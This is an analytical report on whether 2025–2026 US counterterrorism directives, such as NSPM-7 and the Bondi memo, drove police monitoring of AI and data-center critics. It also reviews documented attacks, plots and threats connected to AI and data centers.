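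Brzozowski's argument about incentives still holds. Bondi ordered an FBI intelligence bulletin on antifa and "Antifa-aligned anarchist violent extremist groups" within 60 days, and she ordered none on any other movement. Brzozowski noted that FBI leaders had recently testified to a sharp rise in nihilistic violent extremism, the bureau's term for violence by people who want society to collapse and have no conventional political program. He added that one such person had plotted to kill the president. The memo does not mention that category. He compared the order for a bulletin to past practices, exposed in the 1970s by a Senate inquiry called the Church Committee, in which leaders decided which movements were dangerous and analysts then supplied the details. Under those practices, the FBI listed clergy, students and civil rights leaders as security threats.

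Brzozowski does not think the agents are malicious. He said on a Lawfare podcast that they were "simply reacting to incentives and direction from above." If he is right, agents may pay more attention to left-wing groups without being ordered to investigate anyone's beliefs, and such a shift would be hard to prove from the text of any directive.

### The 2026 counterterrorism strategy

The 2026 strategy contains both the clearest promise not to pursue people for their beliefs and some of the language that most alarms critics. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) quotes the promise that the government will not turn its counterterrorism powers on Americans "who simply disagree with us." In the same passage, Trump pledged to run operations "apolitically" and to base them on realistic threat assessments. NSPM-7 has no comparable sentence.

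The 16-page strategy also makes certain political groups a priority for "rapid identification and neutralization," according to Truthout. These are violent, secular groups with views that Trump called "anti-American, radically pro-transgender, and anarchist." The Washington Times prints the sentence without "and neutralization," and continues with Trump's plan to "map them at home, identify their membership" and trace their ties to organizations such as antifa. Law enforcement would then "cripple them operationally before they can maim or kill the innocent."

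The word "violent" limits this passage, as Bondi's condition limits her memo. Read literally, the "and" before "anarchist" would limit it further, to groups that are violent, anti-American, pro-transgender and anarchist all at once, but Trump probably did not mean it so strictly. NOTUS reported that when his adviser Gorka presented the strategy, he told reporters the government would also target "left-wing" and "anti-American" ideologies, a summary that describes the ideology itself as the target.

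The promise to identify members raises a harder problem than the adjectives do. An arsonist's group may include people who came to two meetings and left, and agents who map its membership will record them too. Trump limited the methods to "all the tools constitutionally available," but he wanted to act before an attack, when there is the least evidence that a group is violent. The word "neutralization" also has a bad history. Truthout recalls that J. Edgar Hoover's FBI ran a program against Black leaders and civil rights groups whose stated aim was to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" them.

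Other critics read the list of ideologies more broadly than the text supports. The Freedom From Religion Foundation warned that the phrase "violent secular political groups" stigmatizes nonreligious Americans. The phrase appears only once, and "secular" most likely distinguishes these groups from the jihadists in another part of the strategy. The foundation also described the targets as secular political groups and transgender advocacy, leaving out "violent," much as WIRED had done with NSPM-7.

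The strategy's omission of the far right is better evidence of political selection. Lawfare reported that it does not mention the far right at all, and when Breitbart asked Gorka whether the country faced a terrorist threat from the violent far right, he answered "No." The Washington Times described left-wing attacks as a growing problem, citing Kirk's murder and an attempt on Trump's life at the White House Correspondents' Dinner less than two weeks earlier. That could justify putting the left first, but not leaving the right out of a document that promises an apolitical assessment.

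### The White House's defense and the critics' reply

The White House can make a strong case that the directives target crimes rather than beliefs. Almost every order to investigate, prosecute or designate someone depends on a crime, on violence or on support for them, and the beliefs appear mostly in descriptions of the offenders. An official who writes that some bombers oppose abortion has not ordered anyone to investigate people who pray outside clinics. Investigators have always asked about motive, and they sorted domestic terrorism by cause long before Trump. Brzozowski himself lists race-based violence, anti-government plots and abortion-related attacks among an agent's ordinary cases.

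The administration also defends the directives as a way to prevent violence. The White House fact sheet described a plan to address every stage of organized violence, from radicalization and recruitment to funding and the final attack, to stop violence "before it occurs." By this reasoning, it is too late after an assassination to ask who had been encouraging the killer. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokesperson, told Kennard that Trump was "a strong supporter of free speech" and called claims to the contrary laughably false. She said that left-wing organizations had fueled riots, coordinated illegal doxing and arranged drop points for weapons, and that the president's actions would put an end to "any illegal activities."

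Trump made this defense harder to accept. The same fact sheet quotes him complaining that the radical left had for years compared people like Kirk to Nazis, and calling this rhetoric "directly responsible for the terrorism that we're seeing." He promised to find everyone who had "contributed" to Kirk's murder and other political violence. Comparing an opponent to a Nazi is usually lawful. If this counts as contributing to terrorism, the restriction to people involved in violence excludes far fewer people than it seems to.

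The Justice Department had trouble with the same distinction. When Kennard asked whether the department would put more Americans under surveillance, a spokesperson sent what looked like a draft reply, vowing to root out anyone "attempting to commit or promote" political violence. In the final version, the department promised to protect civil rights and prosecute "those who break the law," and dropped the word "promote." Someone there apparently saw that promoting violence can be protected speech. But Trump had used the word in NSPM-7, where he told law enforcement to "disband and uproot" organizations that promote organized violence, so the department's final answer was narrower than the order.

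Will Creeley, legal director of the free-speech group FIRE, made the sharpest version of the criticism. He told Kennard that officials were "explicitly listing viewpoints that they don't like as predicates" for a crackdown. A predicate is the factual ground for opening an investigation. Creeley's description of NSPM-7 goes too far, since no order in it makes a viewpoint sufficient for opening a case. But it fairly describes what could happen under section 2(h) if officials use the list in section 1 as their guide.

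FIRE also cites a precedent familiar to conservatives. During the Obama administration, the IRS gave extra scrutiny to nonprofits with "Tea Party" or "Patriots" in their names. It defended this as a shortcut, because other organizations with similar profiles had broken its rules. Tax officials had suspected groups because others with similar politics had misbehaved, which is also the last of the four steps in NSPM-7. They did so without any presidential memorandum that described such politics as a motive for terrorism.

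The ACLU is less concerned with the directives' wording than with the fear they create. It says "the president cannot rewrite the Constitution by memo or otherwise," as quoted in Sisters of Mercy's *NSPM 7 countering or perpetrating political violence* (2025). Hina Shamsi, who directs its National Security Project, called NSPM-7 a deliberate attempt to intimidate the president's opponents, but also wrote that it "contains nothing that we have not seen before," according to Truthout. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) describes charities and activists as additions to Trump's list of enemies within. In this view, the directives give the government no new power over belief but harm people by making them afraid of the powers it already has. Brzozowski told The Spokesman-Review that for anyone deciding whether to attend a protest,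 "the ambiguity will affect your risk profile."

The Brennan Center is concerned about how much the government can do before any court is involved. When the host of On Point asked whether believing certain things at a protest was now enough to make a person a suspect, the center's Faiza Patel began her answer by citing the government's "enormous powers of investigation and prosecution." Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more specific, telling Kennard that agents could open investigations without going before a judge and could buy large amounts of personal data from brokers and from companies that run license plate readers. If he is right, how agents choose whom to investigate matters a great deal, because people wrongly chosen may never find out and so cannot object.

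Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. The directives do steer counterterrorism resources toward violence from one side of politics, and the White House hardly denies it. Choosing among violent offenders by ideology is unfair and may leave other threats unattended, but it is not the same as pursuing people who have done nothing but hold a view. To argue that the directives do that too, critics have to rely on section 2(h), the antifa file review and the plan to map membership. The conditions about violence in the Bondi memo and the strategy weigh against that argument, as do the legal limits in all three documents. The limit in NSPM-7 is the weakest, because Trump required only that officials follow the law and did not tell them which beliefs or activities to leave alone.

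Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, wrote in *Trump's counterterrorism strategy turns toward the culture war* (2026) that under the earlier rules, belief alone, however radical, was not enough to make someone a target. He conceded that the government had not always respected that boundary. The boundary formally remains, in Bondi's footnote and in the strategy's promise about Americans who disagree. But in addition to a rule about conduct and a variety of threats to apply it to, agents now also have a list of suspect ideas from the president.

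### AI in the three texts

NSPM-7 does not mention AI, data centers, or any other technology or infrastructure. The Bondi memo does not mention AI or data centers either. The word "technology" appears there only in the name of an FBI division that helps with the tip line, and "critical infrastructure" appears only in a citation of the Homeland Security Act, whose definition of terrorism covers acts that could destroy such infrastructure. That citation could become important if the government classifies data centers as critical infrastructure, but Bondi did not use it in her instructions.

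The 2026 strategy appears to treat technology only as a weapon. The list of contents in SOF News' *U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy 2026* has no chapter on technology or infrastructure. Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that the government's planned responses to terrorists include cyberattacks. In PBS's *New U.S. counterterror strategy focuses on drug cartels but omits right-wing extremism*, the terrorism researcher Colin Clarke complained that the strategy "barely engages" with AI, drones and other tools that terrorists use. None of the passages that news outlets and Lawfare quoted from the strategy concerns people who oppose AI.

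Anti-capitalism is therefore the only plausible link between the directives and AI critics, and it is weak. Trump and Bondi both listed anti-capitalism without explaining it. Their examples of violence mostly involve immigration enforcement, the police and conservative figures. The only business victim Trump mentioned in NSPM-7 is the "senior healthcare executive" murdered in 2024. An agent could reasonably compare that killing to an attack on the head of an AI company by someone who hates corporations, and NSPM-7 would cover such an attacker on any reading.

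The directives less clearly cover activists who block construction trucks and denounce the power of big technology companies. These activists would match the trespass and the anti-capitalism in NSPM-7, but not Bondi's condition that a person use or threaten violence. Most opponents of data centers do not match at all, because their reasons are local and practical. For example, a resident who tells the county board that a data center will drain the aquifer has not expressed any view on Trump's list.

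## Did the directives cause the monitoring of AI critics?

The directives probably did not start the monitoring of AI critics, though they may have encouraged more of it. The contractor SITE was circulating bulletins about hostility to technology eight months before Trump signed NSPM-7, and no published document shows a federal official asking a local office to watch people who oppose AI. The causes of the reports that analysts wrote after September 2025 are harder to determine. The best test case is a Philadelphia bulletin about data centers, because local analysts produced it ten weeks after NSPM-7 and reporters have described its contents in detail.

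### What would show a link

Press accounts have linked the directives to the monitoring mostly by timing. The opening of the WIRED story, which also appears in Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*, describes a "new effort" that "follows" NSPM-7. Gizmodo wrote that the news came "in the wake of" the memorandum. Both phrases describe only the order of events, though readers could easily take them to mean that the memorandum led to the monitoring.

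Any of the following would be better evidence:

- A report on AI critics that cites NSPM-7 or the Bondi memo as a reason for writing it.
- A request from the FBI, DHS or a task force for information about AI critics.
- A grant condition that rewarded such reports and was already in force when the analysts wrote them.
- A rise in reports on AI critics after September 2025 that growing opposition to AI cannot explain.

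A request would nearly settle the question. A citation would be weaker evidence, because an analyst might mention a presidential memorandum to add weight to a report she would have written anyway. A rise in the number of reports would be the hardest to interpret, because public opposition to local data centers was growing in 2026 and police would probably have written more about it under any president. Researchers would need to compare fusion centers, for example by checking whether those that learned about NSPM-7 early began reporting on AI critics sooner than the others. No one appears to have published such figures.

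The memorandum and the reports could also have a common cause. Even without an order, the killings of Kirk and the healthcare executive, which Trump cited in NSPM-7, could have made local analysts more worried about angry posts, including posts about technology companies.

The directives did influence what agencies wrote on other subjects. Common Dreams, summarizing a Guardian story, described an internal FBI document of November 14, 2025, about investigations into threats against immigration enforcement in 23 regions. It called the document a response to NSPM-7, which Trump had signed seven weeks earlier. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that fusion centers were borrowing the tone and some of the language of Trump's attacks on the left. Their documents drew on his antifa order and on prosecutions that began after NSPM-7. Since agencies evidently responded to the directives when writing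 about immigration protests and antifa, the lack of any such reference in the known passages about AI critics is meaningful but not conclusive evidence that the directives did not cause that monitoring.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

Analysts at Philadelphia's fusion center, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, marked the bulletin "for official use only" and sent it through the national network of fusion centers, according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The section on data centers had no named author and took up about three of 13 pages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media*. An office in Oregon appears to have written the next section. If offices in different states each contributed a few pages, the bulletin was probably a routine digest rather than a response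 to a special request about AI. The Inquirer could not verify the document, but a police spokesman declined to discuss it and did not deny that it was real.

The analysts judged that extremists were interested in data centers and expected them to "escalate their targeting" to disable the facilities. They had "medium confidence" in the threat to the region's data centers and acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any of them. The word "escalate" seems odd given that admission, because neither outlet reports that the analysts had found an attack or attempted attack in the area. The analysts also predicted that extremists would later use cyberattacks on data centers to obtain information or money, which sounds more like ordinary criminal hacking than something an opponent of AI would do.

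For sources, the analysts listed online news, a journal article and DHS reports based on public material. The examples they gave vary a great deal in how alarming they are:

- A post on the Philly Anti-Capitalist blog, titled "Butlerian Jihad Against AI," urged readers to smash their screens and attack. The title refers to a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The post was unsigned and named no target, and its illustration showed an old-fashioned computer struck by arrows.
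- A Facebook meme joked, or perhaps didn't, about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" AI data centers. According to the analysts, commenters discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target."
- One unnamed user wanted to "burn down" data centers, and there was talk of visiting them with explosives.
- A DHS report described a thread on an image board where users discussed attacking data centers with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse.

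The comments about Berwick are the most specific item, because they connect talk of sabotage to a real site. A police analyst could reasonably pass them on to whoever guards it. The meme alone is weak evidence, since The Intercept found other copies unrelated to any particular data center. The blog post looks more like political theater than a plan.

The analysts also wrote that people online had discussed methods ranging from hoax calls to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that police seemed to be trying to "hype up the threat." He has a point about the nuclear material, but arson is a realistic danger, and police should not ignore people who discuss it.

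The DHS report is the only federal contribution to the bulletin that either outlet describes. Someone at DHS was collecting violent talk about data centers by late 2025, and analysts in Philadelphia used the resulting report. But reporting on violent talk is not the same as asking local police to monitor critics, and DHS could have written the report without NSPM-7.

The analysts then listed indicators of an increased short-term threat: more disruptive protest, small acts of vandalism, online calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills." Only vandalism is plainly a crime. An indicator is useful if it is more common before an attack than at other times, but people complain about electricity prices whenever they rise. An analyst who followed the list would conclude after a rate increase that an attack on a data center had become more likely.

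This list draws little from the directives. Analysts applying Trump's list of beliefs would have had no reason to look for complaints about utility bills. The bulletin also has little in common with the Bondi memo. According to Arnold & Porter, the conduct Bondi described as domestic terrorism included organized doxing of law enforcement, mass rioting and destruction, and violent efforts to shut down immigration enforcement. An arson attack on a data center might count as destruction, but her memo was mainly about other things.

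Neither outlet reports that the bulletin cites NSPM-7 or the Bondi memo, and the analysts' listed sources include no directives. The Intercept's article does not mention NSPM-7 at all. Its reporters are sharply critical of the administration and would have had good reason to mention such a citation, so the bulletin probably doesn't contain one.

The Bondi memo almost certainly didn't influence the bulletin. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the bulletin appears to date from December 4, 2025, the day Bondi issued her memo. Analysts had spent the autumn collecting posts, before the memo came out. The 2026 counterterrorism strategy followed five months after the bulletin. Of the directives, only NSPM-7 could have influenced it.

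### Signs of federal influence

The ten weeks between NSPM-7 and the bulletin were long enough for the memorandum to have had an effect, since the FBI produced its document on immigration enforcement in seven. The bulletin also shares the theme of anti-capitalism with the memorandum, because one of its main examples comes from an anti-capitalist blog. But the blog has that word in its name, so the analysts would have had trouble describing it otherwise. They also wrote that it "remains popular" among local anarchists, which suggests that they had known about it for some time. The overlap would be stronger evidence of the memorandum's influence if the analysts had applied the term to a group that was not openly anti-capitalist.

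The FBI's training of local police is better evidence of federal influence. Boguslaw (2026), in *Trump’s New Red Scare Is Coming to State and Local Police*, reported in April that internal FBI emails show the bureau training state and local officers on NSPM-7. He warned that police might now report people to the FBI for criticizing a corporation on social media or sharing a meme about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the healthcare executive. He was predicting the training's effects and did not say the FBI had told officers to make such reports.

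Leaked emails suggest that the FBI briefed the national network of fusion centers, the offices that write bulletins like Philadelphia's, on NSPM-7 and on how they could use their resources to support it, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026). This harshly critical report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee draws on work by the committee's Democratic staff. It cites Boguslaw's story for the claim, so the two accounts amount to one piece of evidence. Still, the emails show a direct channel between the memorandum and the fusion centers.

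The committee does not say when the briefings took place or whether the FBI discussed AI in them. The briefings could have influenced the Philadelphia analysts if they began in October or November 2025, but could help explain only later reports if they began in 2026. Their subject also matters, because a briefing about antifa would not necessarily lead officers to start reading Facebook comments about data centers.

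The FBI also has a new office for carrying out the memorandum, the NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center. In its March 2026 budget request for 2027, the FBI described the center as "recently created", with staff from 10 agencies. The center combines intelligence, operational support and financial analysis "to proactively identify networks" and prosecute domestic terrorists and related criminals. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee linked the center to a joint effort by the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate nonprofits with alleged ties to domestic terrorism.

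In the same passage, the FBI copied Trump's list of views, including anti-capitalism, almost word for word into its own account of political violence. The lead agency now explains domestic terrorism to Congress partly in the president's terms. But the FBI did not mention AI or data centers there, and it kept an older view that lone offenders are hard to detect because they can radicalize independently, whereas Trump had asserted that political violence does not arise without organized campaigns.

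The center could have more influence over what happens to a local report than over an analyst's reasons for writing it. A bulletin shared across the national network can reach federal investigators, and one that mentions anarchist collectives and an anti-capitalist blog might interest an office looking for left-wing networks. Bondi also ordered federal agencies to search their files for antifa-related material. No public evidence shows that such a search turned up the Philadelphia bulletin, but the possibility gives AI critics a reason to care about the directives, even if analysts would have written about the critics anyway.

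A leaked draft of DHS's 2026 threat assessment comes closer to the concerns of AI critics than NSPM-7 does. According to the committee, the draft introduces "class-based or economic grievances" as a possible motive for violence by domestic extremists, without defining the term. A man who attacked a data center after losing his job to automation would fit that description. Klippenstein published the draft in January 2026, so it is unclear whether anyone in Philadelphia could have seen it in time. Still, it suggests that DHS was paying more attention to economic anger in the months after Trump named anti-capitalism as a threat.

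### Grants

Grant money could influence local offices without a direct order. In section 4 of NSPM-7, Trump ordered officials to make domestic terrorism a "national priority area" and create new grants for police, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. DHS cited that section and called domestic terrorism a priority in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), a notice inviting applications for about $1 billion.

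The financial pressure behind that statement is weak. DHS named five areas on which states and cities must spend at least 30% of their main grants, and domestic terrorism is not one of them. At least 10% must go to border and immigration enforcement and at least 3% to election security. DHS also withholds 20% of each award until the recipient proves that it has met certain election requirements. The administration evidently can use funding conditions to influence local governments, but on domestic terrorism it only encouraged states to consult an existing DHS framework.

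States must also include at least one project that supports their fusion center, and they may spend grant money on intelligence analysis and "suspicious activity monitoring." These terms help fund work like the Philadelphia bulletin but do not direct analysts to write about AI. In any case, DHS issued the notice in June 2026, more than six months after the bulletin.

The incentive to write about domestic extremists also predates NSPM-7. Under Biden, FEMA, the DHS agency that runs the program, made domestic violent extremism one of six priority areas for 2024. Recipients had to spend at least 30% of their awards across the six areas, with no separate minimum for extremism. On paper, Biden's grant rules gave the subject higher priority than Trump's did.

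According to the Senate committee, the administration has delayed grants and asked Congress for 25% less than in 2025 for the main state and city programs. With less money to offer, Washington could lose influence over fusion centers, but the centers could also become more eager to please whoever distributes what is left.

### Signs that local analysts acted on their own

Philadelphia had local reasons to write about data centers. The region had about 16 of them, with three more proposed, and the analysts expected "significant pushback" against the new ones. The police department is part of a city government led by a Democratic mayor, who has little political reason to help Trump pursue his opponents. Federal influence is still possible even though the analysts were local, but local concerns could explain the police's interest without an order from Washington.

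The Philadelphia analysts wrote that white supremacists and "nihilistic violent extremists" had also agitated against data centers online. This is stronger evidence that the directives did not cause the monitoring. The directives concentrate on the left, so an analyst trying to please the administration would have had no reason to add white supremacists to a report about anarchists. The categories were also not new, and the analysts did not use the New York police's "anti-tech" label in any passage that the two outlets quote.

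Fusion centers had treated earlier protest movements similarly. The Intercept cites warnings about Black Lives Matter and about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines, movements that were active under presidents of both parties. In 2010, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Ed Rendell, apologized because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm that reported on groups including anti-fracking activists. The pipeline and fracking cases are especially similar to the present one because in each, residents and environmentalists opposed a large industrial project, and analysts whose job included protecting infrastructure described them as a possible threat to it.

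The Senate committee's report discusses antifa, Democratic donors, nonprofits and immigration protesters in two chapters on the targeting of Trump's opponents, but not AI critics. The committee had a strong incentive to list abuses under NSPM-7, and it published the report two months after the WIRED story. It may have considered the subject minor or the evidence too thin, and either would be a reason for caution about linking the directives to the monitoring of AI critics.

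### Three explanations

A direct order from Washington is the least likely explanation. The passages that reporters have quoted show no sign of one, and it would have had to allow analysts to include white supremacists among the suspects. It also could not explain the Capitol Police note on data centers, since that force answers to Congress.

A secret order is possible. The Senate committee cites a news report that the White House blocked a federal bulletin warning local police about terrorism linked to the war with Iran. If the news report is accurate, the White House is willing to interfere with what police read. But blocking one federal bulletin is much easier than secretly commissioning reports from many local offices. The committee has asked the administration to preserve its records on carrying out NSPM-7. If anyone requested reports on AI critics, the request would most likely be in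 those records or in the FBI's emails to fusion centers.

Changed incentives are a more plausible explanation. Analysts can usually tell what their superiors and funders care about without receiving an order. Brendan McQuade, a University of Southern Maine professor who studies fusion centers, told The Intercept that Trump wanted to use the security agencies against "his perceived enemies." He thought the FBI and a Florida fusion center were both responding to that incentive. Brzozowski, the former Justice Department counsel, made a similar argument about FBI agents. McQuade's explanation is convincing for the documents he was commenting on, because they drew on the antifa order and repeated some of the president's language.

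Incentives are a less convincing explanation for the monitoring of AI critics. The Philadelphia analysts did not adopt that language, and they found suspects on both the left and the right. Incentives might still explain smaller choices, such as their attention to an anarchist blog or their decision to send a meme to police across the country. But almost any report written after September 2025 would be consistent with an explanation this flexible. Comparing reports from before and after the FBI's briefings would be one way to test it. If incentives matter, the later reports should contain more about left-wing groups, less about white supremacists, and perhaps more about "anti-capitalism."

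The third explanation, that fusion centers applied an old habit to a new protest movement, fits the Philadelphia bulletin best. It accounts for the familiar categories, the reliance on public posts, the mixture of suspects and the vague forecast. Unlike the other two, it also accounts for the monitoring that took place before NSPM-7. But a constant habit cannot explain why the reports appeared when they did. The rapid spread of data centers and of opposition to them, together with any real threats the analysts had seen, probably explains the timing. The habit also doesn't explain the federal changes, such as the FBI's adoption of Trump's list or the new phrase about economic grievances in the DHS draft.

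The analysts in Philadelphia would probably have written much the same three pages if Trump had never signed NSPM-7. It is harder to be confident about reports from 2026, because by then the FBI was training local police on the memorandum and had opened a center to carry it out. Analysts who had long watched protesters may therefore have had an additional reason to report on the left-wing ones.

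## How much violence against AI and data centers has there been?

News reports describe two attacks on people in the United States over AI or data centers, both in April 2026. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman, and four days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Both attacks could have killed someone, but no one was injured. Reporters have also described a few plots and acts of sabotage less directly connected to AI, and far more threats, many of them against local officials who have no security.

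### The attacks of April 2026

Councilman Ron Gibson woke to gunfire at about 12:45 a.m. on April 6 and later found a note under his doormat reading "No Data Centers," according to *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data center in his district. Fortune (2026) reported that clergy and community leaders had opposed the rezoning at a public hearing, many of them citing pollution and energy costs. Police called the shooting isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026).

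Police had not arrested anyone by September, so the note is the only public evidence of a motive. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, wrote that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project and only one turned to violence. The assumption that the shooter lived in the district is reasonable but unproven.

The Altman case is much better documented. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the firebomb at about 4 a.m. on April 10 and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told guards that he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

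He was also carrying a three-part document, which Business Standard's *Texas man charged with attempted murder in attack on Sam Altman's home* describes. The first part, "Your Last Warning," listed the names and addresses of AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. In the second he argued that AI endangers humanity, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill," he had to set an example. The list and that sentence are the strongest facts in the security case because they suggest he hoped other people would carry out more attacks.

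California prosecutors charged the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. They said the charges carry 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting his mental illness to win a billionaire's support, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported. At a July 8 hearing, Ward said the suspect had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

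The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or to coerce officials. That could be hard to prove, since the people on the list work for companies or invest in them. Prosecutors could also argue that he wanted to intimidate a civilian population, which the federal definition also covers, but they would have to explain how a few dozen executives and investors count as one.

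Two days after the firebombing, someone in a moving car fired a shot outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. Veilleux-Lepage suggested that the two incidents might be early signs of a pattern of threats around prominent AI figures. A suspected negligent discharge is weak evidence of such a pattern, because firing a gun carelessly doesn't imply a grievance against Altman.

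### Plots, sabotage and vandalism

The other cases are harder to count, because AI was a minor motive, the damage was small or the events took place abroad.

- **April 2021, Virginia.** The FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data center and tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. His was the 2021 plot in the Capitol Police note, according to Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*. But Pendley wanted to cripple the internet and hurt the federal government, and he acted before most people had heard of generative AI.
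- **June 2026, Washington.** The FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The plotters' alleged aim was to kill senior officials.
- **July 2026, the Netherlands.** Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center. They objected to its electricity use and to the power of a small number of very rich people.
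- **September 2026, Montreal.** About ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and painted slogans including "burn the data centers," as described by Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. They also damaged a nearby AI company's building. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

Analysts disagree about how much the Washington plot had to do with data centers. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a briefing from a research group that studies political violence, lists concern about data centers' water use among the plot's motives. Abrams, drawing on a criminal affidavit, describes a weaker link. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group whose grievances included data centers taking communities' water. If her account is right, the link is indirect, and the plot is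 a marginal example of violence against data centers.

People have also set fire to Waymo's driverless taxis and sprayed graffiti on robots. In San Francisco, activists stop the taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which does no lasting damage. The most serious physical attacks on data centers in 2026 were acts of war by Iran, whose strikes damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. Those attacks are a good reason to protect data centers, but they are irrelevant to whether police should watch Americans who oppose the centers.

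### The Zizian killings

The Zizians, the group in the New York police report, formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community. Many members of that community worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and LaSota's followers combined that worry with militant veganism and unusual theories about the mind.

Investigators have connected the group to the deaths of four people outside it. Richard and Rita Zajko were shot in their Pennsylvania home on December 31, 2022. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was stabbed to death on January 17, 2025. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. Two people associated with the group also died, one in the Vermont shootout and one in 2022, when Lind fired at tenants who were attacking him.

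Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged* reports that in June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged the Zajkos' daughter in their killing and said authorities did not believe she had acted alone. California prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind, who had been in a rent dispute with the group and was expected to testify against two of its members. Federal prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut over the Vermont shootout.

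None of the four victims was an AI researcher or executive, and none of the killings took place at a company or a data center. The group's fear of AI helps explain how its members met and perhaps why they became so isolated, but it does not make the killings attacks on AI. Counting them as anti-tech violence would raise the death toll from zero to four, and nearly all of the movement's apparent lethality would come from a rent dispute, a family killing and a traffic stop.

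### Threats against officials

Threats are far more common than attacks, and they have effects even when nobody carries them out. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, a September 2026 Scripps News investigation, drew on police reports, emails and voicemails from across the country. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in tears at a public meeting, citing threats over a data center being built there. One caller had told the township that its leaders deserved a "premature early death." Police arrested two Illinois men, in separate cases, for alleged Facebook threats over local data center proposals.

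Some of the anger was based on false information. Callers told leaders in Tyrone Township, Michigan, that they should be gutted like pigs, although the township had no data center in development and had a moratorium on them. A video had spread online that showed township officials refusing to say whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements with a developer. In Cathedral City, California, a construction company owner received obscene calls in the middle of the night from people who thought the houses his crew was building were a data center.

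Officials who passed or considered restrictions on data centers received threats too. The council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on August 3, and within two weeks police told members of a credible death threat, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. It was unclear whether the sender supported or opposed data centers. In Salix, Iowa, a town of 300, the council postponed a vote on a moratorium after posts threatened the entire city government. In Box Elder County, Utah, police were stationed outside the house of a commissioner who had approved a project.

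These cases justify a police response, whatever the number of attacks. A threat can be a crime, and an official in a town of 300 can't hire bodyguards. But police can investigate the sender of a threat without collecting information on everyone who shares their view of data centers. In Emporia, Kansas, the mayor said the threats didn't appear to come from residents, which is another reason to investigate senders rather than local opponents.

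The Soufan Center looked for threats in discussion of data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Overall discussion surged starting in April 2026, which raised the baseline. The most common direct threats were against infrastructure. A small minority of posts threatened council members, planners or companies, and many others used words like "fire" or "kill" without naming a real target.

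Hundreds of posts in a year is a small number for a subject this widely discussed, especially since the total includes posts the researchers did not find credible. The data could also miss some of the most dangerous people, because the researchers searched for talk about data centers and Moreno-Gama, for example, wrote about human extinction.

### Residents removed and arrested

Wilkins wrote that police had also arrested "scores" of people in the United States who protested or defied local leaders at public meetings. In Emporia, officers carried a teacher out of a city commission meeting for clapping after other people spoke. Commissioners had warned the audience to stay quiet. After video of the removal spread, the city received many messages, some threatening, and held its next meetings online without public comment.

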